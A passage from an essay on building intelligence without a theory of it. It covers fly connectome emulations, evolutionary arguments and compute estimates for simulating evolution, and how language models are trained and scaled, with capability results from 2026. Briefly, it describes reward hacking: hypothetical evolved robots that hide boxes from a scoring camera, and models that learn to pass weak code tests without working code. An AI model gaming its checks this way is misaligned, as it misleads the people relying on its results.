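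The journal's editors rated the finding in *The digital sphinx* "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but the reviewers wanted more. The paper explains its result by saying that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's, yet the group had not tried one, which is a serious omission. Two of the reviewers also pointed out that worms crawl with a regular wave, so the worm's circuits might supply a real biological rhythm that the trained network used. In that case the model would still be a bad copy of a fly, but not entirely meaningless. One of the two suspected that behaviours without a simple rhythm, such as navigating by sight, would be harder to fake.

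The same reviewer asked how the researchers could have known that their model was useless if they had not designed it that way. If they had put a fly's brain in the middle and connected the sensors properly, the legs would have moved just as well, and the video would not have shown whether the brain was doing anything.

The comparison with Eon is not exact. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the pieces, while Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. In both accounts, training produced the walking. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, a co-author of the visual model, told the magazine that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying it was fair to call the result "not a full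 blown copy of a fly", and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

Other groups give the wiring a larger role in movement. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fly's whole connectome as the structure of the network that controls the body. The difficulty remains because a network with a fly's connections may also walk for reasons that have little to do with flies. Comparing it with networks that have scrambled connections can show how much the fly's wiring helps.

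### New maps and missing measurements

Eon's fly has no nerve cord. The cord is the insect counterpart of the spinal cord and contains much of the circuitry for moving the legs. Two maps published in 2026 include it. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and cord of a female fly. A fly has around 10<sup>8</sup> synaptic connections, compared with 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>4</sup> in worms and sea squirts, the only species that had been completely mapped before.

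The female map also casts doubt on the idea that the brain steers a passive body. The team simulated how signals travel through the network and found that the neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensors in the same part. The central brain has only a weak influence on these local loops. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* quotes Rachel Wilson of Harvard, one of the researchers, who finds it "kind of a mystery" how such weak connections have such large effects on behaviour. If the loops matter as much as the map suggests, a simulation that replaces the nerve cord with trained controllers leaves out much of what produces a fly's movement.

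The second map, of a male, appeared in September. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. It shows the brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

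Male and female flies respond to some of the same sights and smells in very different ways, yet a comparison of the male brain with the earlier female one found that fewer than 5% of the male's brain neurons are specific to males or differ in form between the sexes. These neurons make so many connections that 12% of the neurons in the male brain are wired differently. A copy of a brain that got a few percent of the neurons wrong could therefore behave very differently from the original.

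Better maps will not provide measurements of what the neurons do. A fly's whole brain fits under a microscope, but air-filled breathing tubes run through it and scatter the light. One group surgically removed tubes and recorded the whole brain 28 times a second. But each point in its images was about 10 micrometres deep, and most of the cell bodies are 2 to 6 micrometres across, so the signals of neighbouring neurons were mixed. In tethered flies beating their wings, researchers have recorded only a few pairs of output neurons at a time.

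One proposal in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is to measure directly how strongly each neuron affects every other, by switching neurons on and watching the rest. With 140,000 neurons, there are about 20 billion pairs to test. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so if unconnected neurons have no direct effect on each other, only about two million pairs need testing. That assumption may not hold, because in the worm experiments signals also travelled between neurons that share no synapse. Flies have about 50 genes for neuropeptides, and nobody can yet track most of these chemicals in a living brain.

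### What a fair test would be

The 2025 report, which Shiu wrote with four others, says the field has no standard way to judge an emulation. It proposes grading models on seven features, from the accuracy of their connections to how they handle learning. On that scale, Shiu's brain model does very well on connections and fairly well on neurons. It gets the lowest grade for learning and for signals such as neuropeptides, because it includes neither.

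A list of features shows what a model contains but not whether it behaves like the animal for the right reasons. To check that, the report recommends testing how the model behaves in a body and how it responds to interference. A model is less likely to pass the interference tests by accident. If silencing a certain neuron makes a real fly stop drinking, silencing the same neuron in the model should have the same effect, but it might not in a network that has only learned to imitate drinking. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of test on six neurons that their model predicted flies need in order to drink water, and five of the predictions were correct.

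The same test should also fail when the wiring is wrong. Researchers could replace the fly's wiring with a shuffled version, a random network or the worm's wiring, and train the links to the body in exactly the same way. If the replacement does as well, the behaviour is not evidence about the copied brain. This takes little computing power, since the models run on ordinary hardware. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommends a random network as a check for this kind of work. The fly model has already passed a version of this check for feeding, but nobody has reported one for Eon's complete fly.

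Even a model that passed both tests might only be a good model of flies in general, not a copy of the fly whose brain researchers mapped. Researchers could check this using lasting habits that differ between genetically identical flies, such as a preference for turning left or right that persists for days. They could measure a fly's preference, map its brain and see whether the simulation turns the same way. They would have to repeat this with many flies, because a simulation would match half the time by chance. That is not yet practical, since each map takes 33 to 44 person-years of work.

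## Evolution: intelligence produced by a process that understands nothing

A copied brain would get its intelligence from a brain that already works, but natural selection produced the first brains with nothing to copy. Animals vary, their offspring inherit many of the variations, and the variations that lead to more surviving offspring become common. Over more than half a billion years, this process turned tiny wormlike creatures into people. Evolution is the standard example of intelligence arising without a designer's understanding because nobody planned the outcome or knew how brains work.

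Programmers can imitate the process with an evolutionary algorithm. The computer starts with a population of random programs and scores each on a test called a fitness function. It deletes the worst, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. The workshop that wired up calculators at random would be doing much the same if it made each new batch by altering the best calculators from the last one.

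Building on the best attempt so far can make a search much faster than starting over each time. Suppose a machine has 100 switches and works perfectly only when all of them are set correctly. Someone who resets every switch at random will need about 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. But if the machine works slightly better with each correct switch, they can flip one randomly chosen switch at a time and keep only the changes that help, which takes about 450 attempts. This shortcut disappears if the machine does nothing until every switch is right. How hard it was for intelligence to evolve therefore depends largely on whether small steps towards it helped organisms survive and reproduce.

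### Chalmers's evolutionary argument

Chalmers used evolution, as well as brain emulation, to argue that human-level AI is coming:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something stops them, there will be AI before long.

As in his emulation argument, "before long" means within centuries. Biologists do not dispute the first premise. Chalmers supports the second by pointing out that evolution produced intelligence without forethought, so people, who can think ahead, should in principle be able to do it much faster.

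A critic could reply that evolution had something people cannot reproduce, such as supernatural help, extraordinary luck or a hugely complex history. Chalmers therefore adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who believes evolution had supernatural help or extraordinary luck then has to reject the first premise, and the second becomes more plausible. The change is less effective against the objection about complex history, because that history could be entirely mechanical and still be too long for anyone to repeat.

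The fact that evolution produced something is also far from proof that people can. A mosquito can fly, find blood and reproduce, and no engineer can build one from scratch. People have also built things unlike anything that has evolved, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors.

### Two conclusions from the same fact

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two conclusions that people draw from the fact that evolution produced intelligence. The first is that intelligence cannot be extremely hard to build, so engineers will probably manage it, by a method that need not resemble evolution. The second is that people could produce intelligence by running an evolutionary algorithm on fast enough computers.

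Both conclusions assume that producing intelligence was not hard for evolution, meaning that a planet like Earth would produce it fairly reliably. The conclusion about engineers also assumes that they can do anything that blind evolution can do without great difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom note that this second assumption needs separate evidence about engineers. Someone confident enough in engineers' cleverness would not need evolution as evidence.

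The conclusion about algorithms implies that engineers would need only a computer that can do in a reasonable time what natural selection did over geological time, not a theory of intelligence. We can calculate roughly how powerful that computer would have to be.

### A billion years of nervous systems in one year

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to simulate every neuron in every animal that has lived since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. They leave out earlier evolution because much of it shaped the chemistry of cells, which a programmer can skip since computers run on electricity.

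| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at any time | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Neurons per insect, taking the fruit fly as typical | 10<sup>5</sup> |
| Neurons in all insects | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Neurons in all animals | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Length of the period | 10<sup>9</sup> years |
| FLOP/s to simulate one neuron | 1 to 10<sup>10</sup> |

The neuron count is deliberately high, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Humans add little to the total. Before farming, there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them, a ten-millionth of the total. The count includes insects, though none were our ancestors, because someone repeating the search would not know in advance which animals would lead to intelligence.

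The computing power needed to simulate each neuron is the most uncertain input. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and a model that lumps many neurons together may take only about 1. A model that tracks the voltages along a neuron's branches can take 10<sup>10</sup>.

To fit a billion years into one, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life:

- Low estimate: 10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s
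- High estimate: 10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s

(Shulman and Bostrom print 10<sup>31</sup> as the low figure, but their inputs multiply out to 10<sup>34</sup>.)

A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the whole job takes between 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP. By comparison, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known AI training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Most laboratories keep their figures secret. But in December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its largest models may have taken more. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of about 10<sup>27</sup>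 for Claude Mythos.

| | FLOP | How many times larger the low estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| The supercomputer LineShine, running for a year | 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10<sup>26</sup> | over 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Claude Mythos (Greenblatt's guess) | 10<sup>27</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
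| All the world's AI chips, running for a year | 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

The last row uses the figure of 15 million H100s reported by 翁. Even if every AI chip in the world were used for nothing else, the computation in the low estimate would take about 700 billion years, far longer than evolution took.

Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach the low estimate in about twenty-one years. But growth on that scale would require far more efficient chips. The run would need 10<sup>19</sup> of today's H100s, which would use about 40,000 times as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

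### The missing world

The estimate covers only brains. It leaves out the bodies they control and the world those bodies live in, which evolution didn't have to simulate. A simulated insect needs something to smell, land on and escape from. If simulating that took only a million operations per second for each insect, it would add another 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s, as much as the low estimate for all the brains. Simulating the world down to the last molecule would take an infeasible amount of computing power.

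Robots evolving in the real world wouldn't need a simulated environment, but they couldn't live a billion times faster than animals. Shulman and Bostrom think the robots might take millions of years to repeat the important steps of evolution, and engineers would first have to build robots that can survive and reproduce in the wild.

A much simpler world might be enough to evolve intelligence. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in a world that consisted of a chessboard and the rules. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close imitation of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence, and suggest an artificial environment that favours abstract reasoning over quick reflexes. Testing a program's abilities might also take far less computation than simulating its whole life. But nobody can be sure that a simple world would produce general intelligence instead of skill at one game, and choosing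 a suitable world may take some insight into what intelligence is for.

### Shortening the search

Evolution was a wasteful way of producing intelligence because intelligence was never its target. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Much selection acted on traits that have little to do with thinking, such as immune systems that have to keep up with parasites. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring, and species could get stuck with a design that worked fairly well but that no small change could improve.

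Programmers could avoid much of this waste. They could score programs directly on intelligence, make the tests gradually harder, and stop trying changes that always fail. They could also use a more efficient kind of search, such as gradient descent, which also requires no understanding of how the finished system will work.

Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation such improvements would save. They wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. The choice makes all the difference:

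| Saving | Low estimate becomes | High estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP |
| 5 orders | 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> |
| 10 orders | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| 25 orders | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

A saving of 10 orders of magnitude would leave both estimates out of reach. A saving of 25 would bring even the high estimate below the computation xAI used for Grok 4, and the low estimate down to what a single H100 can do in half a minute. That last figure is hard to believe, because someone would probably have stumbled on the method already.

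Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument from algorithms to succeed. This was a reasonable judgement about simulating evolution, but their figure is a poor guide to how much computing power other methods of building AI would need. McCandlish says much of the recent progress in AI came from better algorithms, not just more computing power.

### A million planets

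The estimate so far assumes that evolution on one Earth is enough to produce intelligence. But perhaps most planets with life never produce an intelligent species, and Earth was extraordinarily lucky. Our existence is not obviously evidence against this.

If intelligence evolves easily, 900,000 out of a million planets with life might produce a species that can ask how it came about. If intelligence requires a freak accident, only one might. In both cases, every species that asks will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, because the planets where it didn't have nobody to ask. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

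If the second version is true, someone simulating evolution might have to simulate a million planets to produce intelligence once, which would take a million times as much computation. Shulman and Bostrom consider a much worse case, in which intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, far more planets than any computer could simulate.

Luck alone cannot have produced intelligence on Earth, however. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have ever lived. Even 10<sup>40</sup> random guesses could cover every combination of only about 133 bits, and the human genome contains about 6 billion bits. Evolution must therefore have proceeded mostly by gradual improvement, but it could still have included a few extremely improbable steps.

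The objection affects whether people can expect to repeat the process, but not the claim that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it. One example is enough to prove that claim, however lucky the example was.

### Should our existence count as evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether a species should draw any conclusion from its own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from some group of observers, such as intelligent species. In both versions of the story, every member of that group lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding ourselves on one is not evidence for either version.

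Under the *self-indication assumption*, observers should also favour theories on which more observers exist, other things equal. Someone who initially thought the two versions equally likely would come to consider the easy one 900,000 times as likely as the other, because it contains 900,000 times as many species. On this view, evolution is strong evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to produce.

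The self-indication assumption supports that conclusion even against very strong evidence. If the hard version gave odds of one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the assumption would still favour the easy one after scientists had found evidence that made the hard one a trillion trillion times more likely. It also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does. Many people will find these results hard to accept, and they need evidence that does not depend on counting observers.

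### Clever animals that are not our ancestors

The selection effect does not apply to some facts about life on Earth, because we would be here to ask the question whether or not they were true. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats have and our ancestors did not need. Suppose it evolves either on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Since it did evolve here, the second is now 100 times as likely as the first.

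The same reasoning applies to intelligent animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have good memories, communicate by sight and use tools. For their body size, they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

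Learning, memory and tool use evolved from primitive nervous systems several times, so this step was probably not a freak accident. But all these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, so the origin of nerve cells could still have been very unlikely. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious trait that made intelligence easier to evolve. Eyes, for instance, evolved in many different lines, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor.

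A crow's intelligence might also work in a way that cannot be extended to the human level, just as Deep Blue's methods could not be extended beyond chess. No other living species has reached that level, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to reach it may stop others from getting there. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and other human species, such as the Neanderthals, have disappeared.

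### How many lucky steps?

The timing of evolution at first seems to be some evidence that intelligence is unlikely to evolve. Intelligence took roughly 4 billion of the 5.5 billion years for which the Earth can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in the 1980s that there is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most planets like Earth become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

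Hanson used combination locks to work out what such a lucky history would look like. Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so almost everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful attempt, the two easiest locks took 18 seconds and 5 minutes, and the others took 15, 17 and 19 minutes. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes 100 hours looks no harder than one that takes 1, because anyone who got stuck on it ran out of time.

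Hard evolutionary steps would be spread out in the same way, and the time left over at the end would be about as long as the typical gap between them. Earth probably has about a billion years left, so there cannot have been many such steps. More exactly, if intelligence requires *n* hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish in the first 80% of the available time, as Earth did, is about 0.8<sup>n</sup>:

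- 7 hard steps: 21%
- 20 hard steps: 1%
- 100 hard steps: 2 in 10 billion

This makes a long chain of lucky accidents very unlikely, and suggests that at most one hard step happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the locks also show that this method can limit only how many hard steps there were, not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10<sup>1000</sup> would leave the same record as one with odds of one in ten.

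How much such a step matters to engineers depends on where it occurred. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, they can ignore it, because computers do not need cells. If it was the neuron, they have working neurons to study, though their models of neurons may miss something important. A hard step between clever animals and people would be more worrying, since neither line of evidence rules it out. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-sampling assumption gives the evolutionary argument mixed and perhaps moderate support. That seems fair for the claim that engineers can build intelligence by some method. The estimated amount of computing needed is a bigger obstacle than the selection effect to the claim that they could do it by simulating evolution.

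### Selected for offspring

An evolved machine might also have goals its makers did not intend. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, but people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex, status and company, which tended to lead to descendants in the conditions where their ancestors lived. Those conditions have changed, and people now use contraception and eat enough sugar to make themselves ill.

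The same thing could happen in a computer, because a fitness function scores what a program does, not why. Suppose engineers evolve warehouse robots and score them by how tidy the floor looks on camera. Some survivors may put boxes on shelves while others push them out of the camera's view, and both kinds get full marks. Even among those that use the shelves, some may do so only because the shelves in the test warehouse were in a certain place.

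Engineers could add a second camera, but they would have to think of the problem first. Yudkowsky granted that simulated evolution would eventually work, but this sort of ignorance made him doubt that its makers could predict a good outcome. A faster computer would let the engineers test more robots in more warehouses, but they still wouldn't know what a robot with a perfect score would do in a warehouse unlike any of those.

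## Large language models: trained without a theory of intelligence

An evolutionary algorithm changes a program at random and then checks whether the score went up. Gradient descent first calculates which way to change each weight, which avoids an enormous number of failed attempts. Engineers used gradient descent to make large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which can write letters, prove theorems and program computers. These models are the best test so far of whether people can build general intelligence without a theory of it.

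### Predicting the next token

Engineers start with trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A neural network called a transformer takes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The network's weights start random, so its first predictions are useless.

The error for each guess is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The error is 0 if p is 1, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01.

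Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, and knows only two words, "mat" and "moon". The text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the next word is "mat". The model gives "mat" a probability of 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2w</sup>), and w starts at 0.1. One update goes like this:

1. The model gives "mat" a probability of 0.55, so the error is 0.598.
2. Raising w by 0.001 would lower the error by about 0.0009. The slope is therefore −0.9.
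3. The engineers have chosen a step size of 0.5, so the program raises w by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, to 0.55.
4. The model now gives "mat" a probability of 0.75, and the error is 0.287.

A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Nudging each one to measure its slope would take far too long, so the program uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to find every slope in one pass. The program averages the slopes over a large batch of text, adjusts the weights by a much smaller step than in the toy model, and moves on to the next batch.

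Engineers understand this arithmetic and can show that a small enough step will reduce the error on the batch, but they cannot work out from it what the network will learn. A network trained to predict what follows text such as "17 × 24 =" can memorise the answers to common sums, but it has to calculate the answers to unfamiliar ones somehow. The training code contains no method for multiplying, and it is the same whether the text is about sums or about Peru. Yudkowsky had made fun of this plan in his parable of the calculators, in which a network is to be trained to do arithmetic without anyone knowing how it does it.

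### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Engineers therefore train it further on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings of its answers. Since about 2024 they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass tests.

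Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two of them reach the right answer. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, for an average of 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above the average, so the program adjusts the weights to make every token in them more likely. The wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so their tokens become less likely. The method is crude, because it reinforces a bad step in a correct attempt as much as a good one. But over many thousands of problems, steps that tend to help should become more likely.

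In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on maths and programming problems, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The model's score on a difficult American school maths competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it increasingly stopped to check its work and try another approach. Nobody had written a rule telling it to do that, though the text it learned from contains many examples of people checking their work.

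The engineers chose the problems, the scoring and the update rule, but not the strategies the model learned. A correct answer doesn't show which strategy the model used, or whether it would work on a different sort of problem. If the tests for a piece of code are weak, for example, a model may learn to pass them without writing code that works.

### What scaling laws predict

Training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so companies want to know in advance how good it will be. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many smaller training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and got this one:

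error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher. The formula implied that it was too big for the amount of text it had read, so the team spent slightly more computation on a network a quarter of the size, called Chinchilla:

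| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's weights and text | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.81 |

As predicted, Chinchilla did better than Gopher, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60% on a test covering 57 school and professional subjects. Researchers at Epoch AI later found mistakes in how the team had fitted the formula. They kept its general form but got noticeably different numbers when they refitted it.

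This is real understanding of the method, and it saves a great deal of money. But the formula predicts only the error. According to the last row of the table, a hundred times more computation cuts the error from 1.94 to 1.81, which means the probability the model typically gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%. The formula does not indicate whether the larger model will be able to write a working program or spot a flaw in a proof.

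OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from smaller models, but not all of it. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted the finished model's error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It could also predict the success rate on some programming problems. In another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, in cases where a good bet had lost or a bad one had won. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got bigger, but GPT-4 did very well, which nobody could have predicted by extending the trend.

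### More computing or better algorithms?

Epoch AI's finding that training computation has grown about fivefold a year doesn't include improvements in how companies use that computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated those improvements in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by comparing models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of error halved about every eight months (plausible range: five to fourteen months).

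Halving the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months makes training nearly three times as efficient each year. Combined with a fivefold yearly increase in computation, this is equivalent to using fourteen times as much computation with the same algorithms. Measured in doublings, about 60% of the yearly gain comes from more computation and 40% from better algorithms.

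Gains from better algorithms are hard to separate from gains from more computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested many of the algorithmic improvements separately in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In small networks, the ones they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Most of the difference seems to come from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the previous type of network grows with the amount of computation. Someone comparing the two on a small computer would have badly underestimated transformers, which would not have mattered very much without large computers.

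Algorithms may now account for more of the progress. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a fifth of the computation xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. "Algorithms" here includes better training text and reinforcement learning as well as better networks, because companies publish too little for outsiders to separate their effects.

In *Lena, or the road not taken*, the machine learning theorist Misha Belkin writes that people never learned to engineer intelligence from first principles, and instead found that it could be grown with "nearly the same methods that were available in 2000", only on a far larger scale. That is fair for gradient descent and backpropagation, which both predate 2000. Scaling up did require some new ideas, such as the transformer, introduced in 2017, but these were ideas about how to train networks efficiently and did not provide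 a theory of intelligence.

### What the models could do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a different new result about the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns.

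The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That would fill 340,000 pages at fifty lines a page. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in the files really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the files compile, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the separate checks he ran at MIT, including one showing that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

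Mathematicians were therefore certain that the proof was right before they could follow it. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a guide to the argument in ordinary mathematical language, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements, none of which it proved outright, and took some of what it needed from the Lean files. A shorter proof of about 76,000 lines appeared three days later and may be easier to explain.

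Players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, have much less written knowledge to draw on than mathematicians do. They get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with supporting software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score with the standard software as 79%.

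The research nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and a curve fitted to its results gives its time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since models are usually several times faster than people.

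The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

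A model with a two-hour horizon does not reliably complete two-hour tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and seventeen minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take thirty. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much less of an achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

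The larger problem is that the tasks are tidier than most work. Each comes with complete instructions and a program to score the result, and METR compares the models with someone new to the job rather than an employee who has known the project for years. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's method with figures from inside two companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Even if the comparison is only roughly right, a model's horizon on real projects is much shorter than METR's chart suggests.

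Models also do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of METR's less tidy tests. In one, models designed new ways of testing AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

By late 2026 language models outperformed almost everyone at proving theorems and at many kinds of programming, and no person knew as much about as many subjects. They were weaker at deciding what was worth doing, and at long, untidy projects where nobody could score the result quickly. They had not surpassed people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. They also fell short on Hanson's economic test, since output would still have fallen steeply if people had stopped working. But they could do a far wider range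 of tasks than any machine built from a theory of intelligence, and the gap between them and people was closing fast.

### Yudkowsky's change of position

Yudkowsky opens a 2008 post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, with a conversation in which someone asks whether he is using neural networks. He replies, "I think emphatically not." Elsewhere that year he complained that people still promoted neural networks as a revolutionary idea even though the networks had failed for thirty years to produce real AI, but he added that this alone proved nothing.

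In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* answers an objection his younger self could have made, that nobody knows how intelligence works. It replies that past progress "hasn't required much understanding of intelligence." It argues that gradient descent works without such understanding and that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

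He had already accepted the second reason in 2008, when he granted that simulated evolution would eventually work. He did not foresee a search that also works without any understanding but takes vastly less computation.

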